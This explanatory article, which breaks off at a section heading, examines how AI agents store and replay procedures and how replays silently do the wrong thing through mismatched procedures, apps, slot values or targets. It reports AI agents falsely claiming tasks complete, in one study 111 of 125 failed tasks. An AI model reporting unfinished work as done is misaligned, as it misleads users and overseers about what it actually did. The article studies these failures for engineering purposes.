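# When AI assistants replay stored procedures and silently do the wrong thing

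## How does an AI assistant store a procedure and use it again?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it carry out tasks for a user by tapping, typing, scrolling and opening apps on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop. Many of these tasks recur, such as setting a morning alarm, filing an expense claim or downloading a weekly report. Researchers have therefore built agents that save the steps of a successful task and reuse them for later requests, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added versions of this to their desktop apps. Reuse saves time and money, but it also introduces an error that is easy to miss, because the saved steps can finish without any error message and still set the wrong alarm or write to the wrong person.

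### The agent loop

An agent with no saved steps works in a loop. The model reasons about the current screen and chooses an action, the software performs it, and the loop repeats with the new screen. *SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop on an Android phone. The software reads the phone's accessibility tree, a structured list of the on-screen elements with their text, type and position. It puts this list into a prompt with the user's instruction and the actions so far. The model answers with one action from a short menu (tap, type, scroll, go back, launch an app, report success, give up) and, where needed, the number of the element to act on. The software performs the action and reads the screen again, up to 20 times per task.

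Every turn requires a call to the model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged 11.3 calls and 84 seconds on ordinary tasks such as switching on the WiFi or adding a calendar event. They cite an earlier study of desktop agents in which model calls took up 75–94% of the running time. Desktop tasks can take much longer. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's first pass through a desktop task took a median of four and a half minutes and about 572,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for).

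The agent repeats this work when it gets the same task the next day, and it can fail again. The phone agent without memory failed in 57 of 150 rounds. In 46 of those, it tapped the wrong elements or scrolled until it ran out of steps.

### From "Set an alarm for 7:30" to "Wake me up at 6 tomorrow"

Chen and colleagues built SkillDroid to end this repetition. The first time a user asks it to "Set an alarm for 7:30 AM", it has no saved procedure, so the model works through the loop: open the Clock app, go to Alarms, tap the add button, set the time, confirm. Meanwhile the software logs each screen, each action, the element it acted on and the model's written reasoning. This log is called a *trajectory*.

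When the model reports that it has finished, a separate program inspects the phone to check whether the task is done. If it isn't, the model gets a message saying so and up to two more attempts. Only a run that passes this check becomes a *stored procedure*. The test is stricter than most assistants could apply, because Chen and colleagues wrote a checker in advance for each of their 15 task types, and nobody can do that for every request a user might make.

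Next, another model call goes through the trajectory and picks out the values specific to this request, in this case the time. The software replaces the time with a *slot*, a blank with a type (text, time, phone number or web address), and turns the instruction into a pattern, roughly "Set an alarm for {time}". For each step, it stores the action, a description of the element to act on, and a fingerprint of the screen that should be showing at that point.

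The element descriptions need some care, because buttons move and labels change. SkillDroid records up to six features of each element and gives each a fixed weight: 0.40 for the identifier that the app's developer assigned, 0.20 for the visible text, 0.15 for the accessibility description, 0.10 for the element's class, 0.10 for the element that contains it and 0.05 for its position among its neighbours. When the procedure runs again, every element *e* on the current screen gets a score:

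$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{total weight of the recorded features that } e \text{ matches}}{\text{total weight of all recorded features}}$$

The software acts on the highest-scoring element if it scores at least 0.5. When all six features are recorded, a button that has kept its identifier and text but changed in every other way scores 0.60, which is enough. If the app is the right one but some elements have shifted, the threshold drops to 0.3. An element with the right text and description but a different identifier then scores 0.35, and the software taps it. Chen and colleagues openly accept this as "a controlled risk of misidentification" to keep the replay going.

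Some days later the user types "Wake me up at 6 tomorrow", which has almost no wording in common with the stored pattern. The software has to decide which stored procedure fits, if any (this is *matching*), and put the new time into the slot. For a loosely worded request like this one, SkillDroid uses a single model call to confirm the match and extract the time. During the *replay* that follows, the software goes through the stored steps in order, finds each element by its score and acts on it, without calling the model to decide what to do.

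A procedure recorded from "Set an alarm for 7:30 AM" has a slot for the time but none for the day, so it can't use the word "tomorrow" in a later request. This is usually harmless for an alarm, which rings at the next 6 o'clock anyway, but it would matter for a train ticket. Time pickers also show different elements from one use to the next, so the stored description may not match anything on the screen. SkillDroid then asks the model about that one step and returns to the stored ones.

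It can make two such calls in a row and five in all. If it needs more, it stops using the stored procedure and returns the task to the ordinary loop, with a list of the steps already done. This *fallback* happens immediately if the phone is showing a different app from the one in the recording. Failures also count against the procedure. The first saved version of the alarm procedure succeeded in only 40% of its uses. A new version, recorded from a run without the permission dialogs and retries in the original recording, succeeded in 100%.

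### What reuse saves

Over the same 150 rounds, SkillDroid made 49% fewer model calls than the memoryless agent and finished 18% sooner on average. In the 35 rounds that ran with no model calls, it was 2.4 times as fast.

The 18% is much smaller than the 2.4-fold gain partly because fallback is slow. In 29 rounds, SkillDroid began a replay, abandoned it and worked out the task from scratch. These rounds took 113 seconds on average, compared with 84 seconds for the agent that never tried to replay anything. Developers who want to save time therefore have a reason to keep fallbacks rare, and one way to do that is to let doubtful replays continue.

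Some of the saving in calls probably comes from the model's weakness. Chen and colleagues ran the main test on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that often got lost, and a replay avoids the calls it would have made while lost. In a shorter test with the stronger GPT-4o, which needed fewer calls to begin with, the average fell from 6.6 calls per task while the system was building its library to 4.2 in the next phase, once it could reuse what it had saved.

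### Text in the prompt, direct execution, and mixtures

SkillDroid takes the model out of most steps, while other systems keep it in and give it stored routines to read. Agent Workflow Memory, by Wang, Mao, Fried and Neubig, derives reusable routines from earlier work and places them in the model's prompt as text hints. The model still looks at every screen and chooses every action, so the loop and most of its computation remain. But the model has a chance at each step to depart from a routine that does not suit the new request.

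With direct execution, the stored procedure is closer to a small program. It contains the actions, element descriptions, slots and expected screens from the alarm example, and software can run it without calling a model. In practice, more than half of the SkillDroid rounds that ended in a completed replay used at least one model call, either to confirm the match or to get past a difficult step.

EchoPath, the desktop system of Zhao and colleagues, makes the mixture its design. Each of its stored procedures holds:

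- phrases that describe the task, for finding the procedure again;
- the application it belongs to, and the preconditions that must hold before it may run;
- the list of actions;
- pictures of the buttons and fields those actions touched, with screen size and coordinates;
- a list of the inputs that may change, such as a file name or a search term;
- evidence that the original run produced the right result.

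Everything outside the list of changeable inputs stays fixed. A new request can change the text typed into a search box, for example, but not the save command that follows. To click a button, EchoPath finds the button's stored picture on the current screen and calculates new coordinates instead of reusing the old ones, so a replay can still work after the window moves or the resolution changes.

When a step does not fit but the procedure still looks right and only the button is hard to find, the model only has to locate the button. If the wrong application is open, a required document is missing, or the new task would require changing one of the procedure's fixed parts, EchoPath rejects the replay and the model plans from the live screen, sometimes using the old procedure as a reference. Compared with a method that puts old trajectories into the prompt, EchoPath cut median token use by more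 than 90% and median running time by about 60%.

Some systems fall between these designs. MobileGPT, an earlier phone agent that Chen and colleagues describe as the most similar to their own, saves procedures for parts of a task and uses a lighter model to select among them and fill in the slots. The saved procedures are more than text in a prompt, but replaying them still requires a model call at every step.

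### History

The idea is much older than language models. *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026) traces programming by demonstration, the attempt to let people show a computer what to do without writing code, back to the mid-1980s. Two books became landmarks of that research: *Watch What I Do* by Allen Cypher, from 1993, and *Your Wish Is My Command* by Henry Lieberman, from 2001. Researchers wanted to capture a user's actions and generalise them into a procedure that would work on other data. Macro recorders, a related everyday tool, mostly repeated literal clicks and broke when a dialogue box moved by a few pixels. Later tools were less literal: Sikuli (2009) used screenshots to find things on the screen, and Ringer (2016) automated websites from a demonstration. But Zhao and colleagues still count both among the scripts that fail when layouts change or applications update.

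Language models revived the idea in another form. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, wrote JavaScript functions, kept the ones that worked and looked them up by similarity of meaning. Other agents saved lessons in words. Reflexion kept written reflections on its attempts, and ExpeL drew insights from comparing trajectories. Chen and colleagues point out that the skill libraries were developed in settings where the layout is fixed and the same action always has the same effect. On a phone, pop-ups, updates and changing content can change both the layout and what an action does.

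### Record & Replay

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI released a recording feature for Codex, its agent for programming and office work. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation, the user chooses "Record a skill" from a menu, adds any helpful context, gives permission and then performs the task on a Mac. The app captures the actions and the window content until the user stops the recording. Codex then drafts a skill, which the user can read and edit. It describes when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* gives the example of uploading a YouTube video with its metadata, thumbnail and subtitles.

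The user opens a new conversation, asks Codex to use the skill and supplies whatever is different this time, such as the file to upload or the date range of a report. The user therefore chooses the procedure and fills the slots by hand, whereas SkillDroid does both in software. OpenAI advises users to name any variable inputs before they start recording. It also suggests editing the skill afterwards to add preferences that a recording cannot show, such as naming conventions, default values and decision points.

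The feature is closer to Agent Workflow Memory than to a macro, despite its name. The documentation describes the skill as "reusable context for the task". Codex completes the task with whatever tools are available, including website actions and plugins that the user didn't use while recording. The documentation mentions no mode in which stored steps run without the model. Vaughan likewise says that the skill file describes the logic of the task in plain language and contains no screen coordinates.

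At launch, Record & Replay ran only on macOS, required Computer Use (the function that lets Codex operate desktop apps), and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Computer Use had reached the EU two days earlier, so the restriction was specific to Record & Replay. On 9 July OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows, and by late August Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* offered ordinary ChatGPT users sample prompts for the feature. Record & Replay still seems to be limited to macOS and unavailable in the excluded countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no extension to Windows or those countries between 25 June and 30 October, although in August they announced a European extension for Computer History, a separate feature that lets ChatGPT refer back to a user's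 activity on a Mac.

Anthropic followed in July 2026 with "Teach Claude a skill", a feature of its Claude desktop app. According to *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026), users record their screen while explaining aloud what they are doing, and Claude can later reuse the workflow for recurring work such as reports, spreadsheets and sorting files.

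## What makes a wrong replay silent?

When a replay stops with an error, the agent can fall back and work the task out afresh. When a replay finishes with the wrong result, the agent has no reason to fall back. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, separates these cases by comparing what an action did with what it should have done. There are three possible outcomes, shown here with a request for a 6 o'clock alarm:

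- Success: the action has the intended effect. The phone has an alarm for 6:00.
- Clean failure: the software refuses the action, or the action has no effect, and the agent finds out. The replay can't find the "Save" button and returns the task to the model.
- Silent failure: the action takes effect, the effect is not the intended one, and nothing raises an error. The replay saves an alarm for 7:30.

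A wrong replay is silent when the agent gets no sign that anything went wrong. The user may still notice that an alarm is set for the wrong time, but only by looking at the list of alarms. Althoubi points out that common safeguards don't help much either. Software that undoes failed work needs an error to trigger it, a test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part, and nobody can inspect every action of a fast agent.

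### An experiment with code edits

Althoubi measured silent failures in the edits that AI agents make to program files. A file can change after an agent reads it but before the agent's edit is applied, much as an app can change between recording and replay. The experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi defined the correct final version of each file in advance and counted any other result as a failure. Althoubi then wrote each edit in several formats, shifted the lines or changed the indentation of the file, and applied the edit, for a total of 23,040 trials.

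Some formats identify the place to edit by position, as in "replace lines 40 to 52". Others quote the code to replace or the lines around it, and the software searches the file for that text.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct in an unchanged file | Correct in a changed file | Silent failure in a changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted text, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
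| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff (changed lines plus their neighbours) | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |

When lines shifted by just one, every line-number edit failed, and 99.1% of them corrupted the file without an error. A line number nearly always points to some line, and the software has nothing to check that line against. When an edit quoted text instead, the software could detect that the text was missing and reject the edit. Exact matching rejected more than 80% of the edits to changed files.

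Approximate matching recovered most of those edits but let some errors through. When one edit changed several places in a file, each quoted piece was shorter, and the silent failure rate rose from 2.3% to 39%. Edits that identified a function by name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

The zeros in the table also depend on the software refusing an edit when the quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi had the software take the first match instead, exact matching failed silently in 2.0% of trials. A stricter program accepted an approximate match only if it was very close and clearly better than the runner-up. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits correctly in changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

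The 99.1% failure rate applies only once a file has shifted, and doesn't measure how often files shift in practice. Althoubi made the changes artificially, on one computer, and tried only nine edits written by a real model. But the pattern recurred in 55 edits to a separate code library, where using line numbers failed silently every time.

### From lines of code to screens

Althoubi did not test any screens, so applying these results to phones and desktops is an analogy. A stored screen coordinate resembles a line number, because a tap at that point lands on whatever is there now. If a new message has pushed a list of chats down by one row, the tap opens a different chat. A stored description of a button, or a stored picture like those Zhao and colleagues use, is more like quoted text, because the software can stop if it fails to find a match.

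The analogy is imperfect because a tap can also land on empty space and do nothing. The software catches that failure only if it checks whether the screen changed. Otherwise the replay continues to its next step on a screen that doesn't match the recording.

Replay systems also differ in how they handle ambiguous matches. SkillDroid acts on the highest-scoring element above a threshold, and Chen and colleagues describe no rule that it must clearly beat the second-best. EchoPath refuses ambiguous matches. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 200 recorded clicks by randomly resizing the original screenshots and having EchoPath look for the stored picture of each target. It accepted a match for 190, all within 10 pixels of the correct point, and most of its refusals involved repeated or nearly identical targets. But the correct target was present in every screenshot, so the test doesn't measure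 how often EchoPath would accept a lookalike when the real target is missing.

### Executable but not applicable

A replay can find the right button and still do the wrong thing. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether the agent can carry out a stored step on the current screen (*executability*) and whether doing so advances the new task (*applicability*).

A replay can silently do the wrong thing when a step is executable but not applicable. If the user asked to archive an email and the stored procedure deletes one, the "Delete" button is present and looks just as it did in the recording, so the replay taps it. A step that the software can't execute stops the replay, whether or not the step is applicable. For example, if an app update has moved the "Save" button into a menu, the step still applies, but the replay stops and the model can look for the button.

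Software can check whether a step is executable by comparing the screen with the recording, but to check whether the step is applicable, it has to compare the step with the new instruction. A purely mechanical replay uses the instruction only to choose a procedure and fill the slots. Althoubi's checks also test only whether an action can be carried out as written, not whether it is the right action. Finding buttons more reliably would therefore prevent some silent failures, but not the email deletion.

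Steps that carry an old value are a borderline case. Bai and colleagues define them as not executable so that their system won't replay them unchanged, but they are executable in the everyday sense. The software can type last week's amount into this week's form, and the form will accept it.

A step that can't be executed is a warning, but replay software may ignore it. When SkillDroid can't find the element for one step but can find the element for a later step, it skips ahead. It treats the missing steps as leftovers from the recording, such as responding to a permission dialog that appears only once. Chen and colleagues report that SkillDroid skipped 22 steps this way across 14 rounds, and that all 14 rounds succeeded. But the same rule could skip a step that matters, such as choosing a recipient, if the "Send" button is already on the screen.

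### Six kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented. In each one, the replay or its fallback finishes, and the agent has no sign that the result is wrong.

| Error | Example | What the user sees | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong procedure | The user asks to archive an email thread, and the assistant replays "delete thread". | The thread has left the inbox, as expected. | Every button was there and responded. |
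| Wrong app | The user asks for a WhatsApp message to Maria, and the assistant replays a procedure for ordinary text messages. | A report that the message went out, but nothing new in WhatsApp. | The phone shows the same app as the recording. |
| Wrong slot value | The user asks for an alarm at 6:00, and the replay enters 7:30 from the old task. | A new alarm with the wrong time. | The time picker accepted a valid time. |
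| Wrong on-screen target | The user asks for a message to Anna Berg, and the replay opens the chat with Anna Bergman. | The message is in someone else's chat. | The text box and "Send" button appeared as expected. |
| Procedure out of date | The user's employer has a new expense form, and the replay submits the old one, which still opens. | A confirmation, but no payment later. | The screens match the recording. |
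| Repeated side effect | The replay places an order but doesn't recognise the confirmation page, so the fallback orders again. | One report of success and two charges. | A failed attempt, then a successful one. |

These errors are silent only when the wrong route still works. If the employer had deleted the old expense form, the replay would have stopped there.

SkillDroid's check for an unexpected app misses the wrong-app case because the recording itself is for the wrong app. SkillDroid has to catch this error earlier, when it matches the instruction to a procedure. The repeated order happens when replay hands over to the fallback. SkillDroid's list of completed steps guards against this as long as the list is correct.

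*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader catalogue of agent failures, compiled from 55 studies. Its 36 categories are grouped by the part of the system involved, such as memory, tools or the user interface. The closest to a wrong replay is "misaligned memory recall", in which an agent retrieves a correct, up-to-date memory because it resembles the current request, even though the memory comes from a task with a different goal or different assumptions. In one example, an agent driving in a city reused a memory from a task meant only for simulation, which led to safety violations.

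This category covers the wrong procedure and the wrong app. Zhou and colleagues put outdated memories and clicks on the wrong element in separate categories, and they have no specific category for an old value in the right procedure or for an action performed twice. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for memories that an attacker has planted. Zhou and colleagues' catalogue also mixes loud failures, such as an unavailable tool, with silent ones. Software can retry after a timeout but has nothing to react to after a silent failure, so the remedies they list for misaligned recall take effect before the agent acts and concern which memories to save, delete or retrieve.

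### When does a replay count as finished?

In the ordinary agent loop, the model has a chance to catch a mistake each time it looks at the screen. It might notice, for example, that the name above the chat is Bergman, not Berg. A mechanical replay lacks these chances. SkillDroid counts a replay as complete once all its steps have run, which Chen and colleagues call "a mechanical condition, not an LLM judgment". A replay that sets an alarm for the wrong time therefore still counts as complete.

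Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because models often report a task as finished when it isn't. Their agent without memory did so in 8 of its 57 failures, while SkillDroid had no such failures. In some of those 8, the agent without memory had opened a settings screen without flipping the switch, or tapped a search suggestion without running the requested search.

Other studies found false claims of completion to be a larger share of failures:

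- *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failed tasks from a system that divides work among several agents. In 111 of them, the system reported success.
- In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), between 34% and 77% of the failures of text-based browser agents ended with the agent stopping on an apparent success while a required change was missing.
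- *VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a desktop agent designed to avoid stopping too early. It completed 77.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of desktop agents, but false completion was still its most common failure.

These figures show that a model's own verdict is a weak check on the result. They cover only failed tasks, so they don't measure how often users receive a false report.

A finished replay isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues could count SkillDroid's false completions only because their prewritten checkers inspected the phone after every round. The checkers found that all 79 completed replays produced the right result, which is good evidence that replay works when the procedure fits. But the instructions were variations on 15 known task types, and Chen and colleagues designed none of them to resemble a stored task while requiring a different one. An assistant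 without such checkers would know only that the steps had run. If it told the user that the task was done after a wrong replay, its report would be as false as the model's.

Codex keeps the model involved to the end. The verification instructions OpenAI describes give the model a chance to catch a wrong recipient or date, but the check still depends on the model's judgement.

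## How does an instruction get matched to the wrong procedure or the wrong app?

Screen checks can't detect that a replay is following the wrong procedure, so the software has to choose the right one at the start. It is most likely to choose the wrong one when given a *near-miss*, an instruction that closely resembles a stored one but needs a different procedure, app or value.

### SkillDroid's matcher, step by step

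SkillDroid begins by working out which app the instruction calls for. Chen and colleagues give it three rules, which it tries in this order:

1. A phrase such as "in Chrome" or "using Maps" settles the app.
2. If there is no such phrase, an ending such as ".com" points to the browser. "Open youtube.com" therefore goes to Chrome, even if the phone has a YouTube app.
3. Otherwise, the software looks for keywords from a list of known apps, and the longest keyword wins. For example, "phone number" points to Contacts and not to the dialler.

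The software then compares the instruction with its stored text patterns, such as "Search for {search_query} in Chrome", where {search_query} is a slot that accepts any text. The words outside the slot have to match. If they do, the software fills the slot with the corresponding text from the instruction, without using a model to confirm the match. Suppose a stored pattern is "Create a note called {title}" and the user types "Create a note called Groceries and share it with Anna". The pattern fits, so the replay creates a note titled "Groceries and share it with Anna" but doesn't share it.

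If no pattern fits, SkillDroid turns to sentence similarity. A small language model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and sentences with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

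A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. SkillDroid keeps every procedure that scores above 0.40. Chen and colleagues set this threshold low so that "Wake me up at 6" can match the procedure for "Set an alarm for {time}".

A threshold that low also lets in many wrong candidates. SkillDroid relies on its confirming model call to reject them. Chen and colleagues write that this call prevents incorrect replays, but they don't report how many wrong candidates reached it or how many it approved.

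Finally, a filter removes any procedure whose app differs from the one SkillDroid inferred at the start. In the 135 rounds after the first library-building phase, 107 instructions passed every stage.

The SkillDroid experiment happened to include two tasks that could be confused, creating a contact and deleting one, which use the same app and much the same wording. SkillDroid had a stored procedure for deleting a contact. It failed at creating one in all 13 attempts, so it should have had no stored procedure for that task. Every completed replay in the experiment produced the right result, so none of the 13 requests to create a contact ended in a completed deletion. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one pair of tasks.

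### When the instruction names no app

If SkillDroid infers the wrong app from an instruction, its app filter can't correct the mistake. Suppose a user types "Message Maria that I'm late" and always writes to Maria on WhatsApp. If the keyword list links "message" to the phone's ordinary text-message app, SkillDroid will look for a procedure in that app. The stored text-message procedure then passes the filter because its app matches the wrongly inferred one. Chen and colleagues don't describe any step for finding out which of two suitable apps the user prefers.

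An explicit phrase can mislead the software too. "Search for tips on using Maps" contains "using Maps", but the user wants a web search.

In EchoPath, Zhao and colleagues use a more permissive rule. The app names must match exactly if both the request and the stored procedure have one; otherwise, the check passes. "Send the report to Maria" names no app, so it passes for every procedure in the library, whether the procedure uses Outlook or Gmail. EchoPath then chooses mainly by how many words the request shares with each stored description, and those words may not show which account the user meant. If the library contains only an Outlook procedure, EchoPath has no alternative to compare it with.

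### Why similar sentences can need different actions

Sentence similarity mostly reflects what two sentences are about. "Turn on the WiFi" and "Turn off the WiFi" are both about WiFi and differ by only one word, but that word decides what the phone should do.

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) reports a similarity score of 0.91 for "check email" and "send email", although they need completely different steps. "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" scored only about 0.65, although they are the same request. Any threshold low enough to accept the second pair also accepts the first. If SkillDroid's embedding model gives comparable scores, both pairs would easily pass its threshold of 0.40.

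Some differences between sentences should not affect the match. "Check email from Alice" and "Check email from Bob" need the same procedure with a different name. One remedy is to replace names with placeholders before comparing requests. When Basu tried this, the method found a match for 69.3% of requests, but only 48.1% of those matches were right. Without the name, "Check email from Alice" and "Send email to Alice" produce similar templates, even though they need different procedures.

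Names can also be too alike to tell apart easily. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of George H.W. Bush and George W. Bush, whose names are almost identical as text. An assistant has the same difficulty when two names in its contact list are similar.

A classifier can score well overall and still make these errors. Basu compared a classifier that sorts commands by action and subject with one that sorts them by subject alone. On one set of assistant commands, the subject-only version was slightly more accurate (92.7% against 90.1%), but it could not distinguish checking email from sending it.

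Xin and Abouelseoud used about 210,000 requests to measure how often a similarity threshold leads to a wrong result. They studied caches that reuse a model's old answers and perform no actions, but the matching problem is the same. For example, "How do I pause my subscription" closely resembles "How do I cancel my subscription".

| Requests | Threshold | Requests answered from the cache | Requests answered wrongly | Share of reused answers that were wrong |
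|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 16.6% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. A human check found mistakes in the labels that mark answers as right or wrong, especially for very similar requests, so these error rates are somewhat too high. But even a threshold of 0.97, which sounds strict, let through many wrong answers.

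Xin and Abouelseoud also had a small model check the doubtful matches before the cache used them, much as SkillDroid does. On web searches, between 21% and 50% of the matches the model approved were wrong, depending on the settings. Raising the similarity threshold usually worked better than adding the model. But after training on labelled examples from the same kind of requests, the model beat a plain threshold on all three datasets they tried.

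SkillDroid's confirming model, GPT-4o mini, is far more capable than that small checker, so it probably makes fewer mistakes. But a larger general model isn't always better at this task. In Basu's tests, a 20-billion-parameter model given no examples sorted 68.8% of commands into the correct category out of eight. A model about a thousandth of that size reached 91.1% after training on eight examples per category.

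### How two systems chose their thresholds

*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) describes AgentReuse, a system that stores the plan for a task and reuses it with new details. AgentReuse first assigns each request to a category such as "book" or "play". It then removes the details, so "Book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow" becomes "Book a ticket from to". If the remaining text scores at least 0.75 for similarity to a stored request in the same category, AgentReuse uses that request's plan. Li and colleagues call 0.75 an empirical value.

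They tested AgentReuse on 2,644 requests, and it correctly reused a plan for 2,464 of them. They don't say how many of the other 180 were false acceptances, but the number follows from the precision, recall and accuracy that they report. There were 17 false acceptances, 126 missed chances to reuse a plan and 37 correct refusals. The same calculation works for the other methods in their comparison, all at a threshold of 0.75:

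| Method | Correct reuses | Missed reuses | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentReuse | 2,464 | 126 | 17 |
| AgentReuse, searching all categories | 2,479 | 111 | 36 |
| AgentReuse, with details left in the text | 2,140 | 450 | 7 |
| GPTCache (compares whole requests) | 2,183 | 407 | 25 |
| MeanCache (compares shortened embeddings) | 1,167 | 1,423 | 1 |

Removing the details made requests look more alike, whether they were for the same task or different ones. This recovered more than 300 missed reuses but raised false acceptances from 7 to 17. Searching only within one category cut false acceptances from 36 to 17 with little downside.

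In a test of 2,644 requests, 54 had no reusable plan, and AgentReuse wrongly reused a plan for 17 of them (31%). Those 17 errors were only 0.7% of its 2,481 reuses because so few requests in the test lacked a reusable plan.

Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, avoid comparing whole sentences because they found that names and other details distort the score. Their system asks a small model for a keyword that describes the general goal. A question about Costco's finances becomes "working capital ratio", and a later question about Best Buy with the same keyword reuses the plan. By default, the two keywords must be identical. Zhang and colleagues also tried looser matching on a set of financial questions:

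| Required similarity of keywords | Questions that reused a plan | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | 85.5% |
| Above 80% | 54% | 83.0% |
| Above 60% | 64% | 77.0% |

Without reusing stored plans, the system answered 91% correctly. Wrong matches probably explain only part of the drop in accuracy with reuse, because a weaker model takes over the planning whenever the system finds a stored plan.

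Even an exact keyword match can select the wrong procedure if the keywords are too general. If the small model reduces both "archive this thread" and "delete this thread" to "email management", their keywords are identical. Very short commands also give the model little information, and Basu found that keyword matching did poorly on commands of three to eight words.

### How a small error rate becomes a large share of wrong replays

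The share of replays that are wrong depends on both the matcher and how many instructions have a fitting stored procedure. Suppose a user gives 1,000 instructions, and 300 of them have a fitting procedure. If the matcher accepts 95% of those 300 and always picks the right procedure, it produces 285 correct replays. If it also accepts 3% of the other 700, it produces 21 wrong ones, so 6.9% of its 306 replays are wrong.

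If *f* is the share of instructions with a fitting procedure, the general formula is:

$$\text{share of replays that are wrong} = \frac{0.03\,(1-f)}{0.95\,f + 0.03\,(1-f)}$$

The same matcher gives very different results for different users:

| Instructions with a fitting procedure | Correct replays | Wrong replays | Share of replays that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 95 | 27 | 22.1% |
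| 300 of 1,000 | 285 | 21 | 6.9% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 475 | 15 | 3.1% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 760 | 6 | 0.8% |

A new user with few stored procedures is probably near the top of this table, and someone who repeats the same few office tasks is nearer the bottom. A laboratory test in which nearly every instruction has a stored procedure is lower still, so almost any matcher will look safe in it.

In AgentReuse's test, 98% of requests had a reusable plan, but Li and colleagues report that only about 30% of real requests to such assistants are identical or similar to one another. If 30% of requests had a reusable plan and AgentReuse made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would reuse a plan correctly about 285 times and wrongly about 220 times per 1,000 requests, so about 44% of its reuses would be wrong.

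That figure is a reason to be wary of the test, but it isn't a forecast. The 31% false acceptance rate comes from only 54 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. The share of real requests with a reusable plan may also be well above 30%, because two requests can need the same plan even when their overall meanings aren't similar.

The 3% in the example is also an average, and it can hide large differences between kinds of instruction. Suppose 100 of the 700 instructions without a fitting procedure are near-misses, and the matcher accepts 20 of them but only one of the 600 that are unrelated to any stored task. The overall error rate is still 3%, but a test that used only unrelated instructions would measure about 0.2%.

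### Caches that limit their error rate

Some caches let the operator set a maximum error rate instead of a similarity threshold. Basu describes a way to do this for agents. The operator first collects *n* instructions and labels each with the correct procedure. The software then picks the lowest threshold τ that satisfies:

$$\hat{R}(\tau) + C \le \alpha, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

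Here R̂(τ) is the share of the labelled instructions for which the matcher accepts a wrong procedure, and α is the highest error rate the operator will tolerate. *C* is a safety margin for the limited sample size, and δ is the chance that the true error rate exceeds α anyway.

The safety margin is large for a personal assistant. With δ at 5%, it is 12 percentage points for 100 labelled instructions and 3.9 points for 1,000. An operator with 100 instructions couldn't promise an error rate below 12%, even if the matcher had made no mistakes on them. Another formula that Basu tests lowers the margin for an error-free matcher to 1.2 points at 1,000 instructions but doesn't lower it at 100.

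Stricter thresholds also leave fewer instructions to replay. On a simple set of commands with eight categories, Basu's classifier accepted 88% of commands and got 4.6% of its decisions wrong. On a more realistic set with 20 categories, it was still wrong 15.2% of the time when it accepted only 16.4% of commands. To avoid errors altogether, it could accept only 9 of 280 commands.

vCache, by Schroeder and colleagues, learns a separate threshold for each stored answer. Xin and Abouelseoud rebuilt it and set error limits between 1% and 7%. It gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of requests, but it answered at most 3.6% of requests from the cache. Before vCache can reuse an answer, that answer has to be the closest match for at least four later requests, and the model has to answer all of those afresh. For a weekly expense report, that would mean at least four more weeks of full reasoning before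 the first replay.

Newer caches get more reuse out of the same error limit. *MVR-cache* (2026) reports more reuse than earlier methods, with the error rate still below the chosen limit. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) presents a cache called Surplus, which stayed within its limit in all 15 test settings and reused 40% more answers than vCache when requests came in random order.

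These limits usually apply to errors as a share of all requests. In the example with 1,000 instructions, the matcher would satisfy a 3% limit because its 21 wrong replays are 2.1% of the instructions, even though they are 6.9% of the replays. The guarantees can also fail when users start asking for different things. If the share of familiar instructions drops, the same threshold produces more errors than it did on the labelled sample.

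These methods would be hard to use for replayed actions. A cache can test an old answer by asking the model for a new one and comparing the two, but an assistant can't test a payment procedure by making the payment again. It would need labels from users or from a safe copy of the app.

### Why a cluttered library is an easier test

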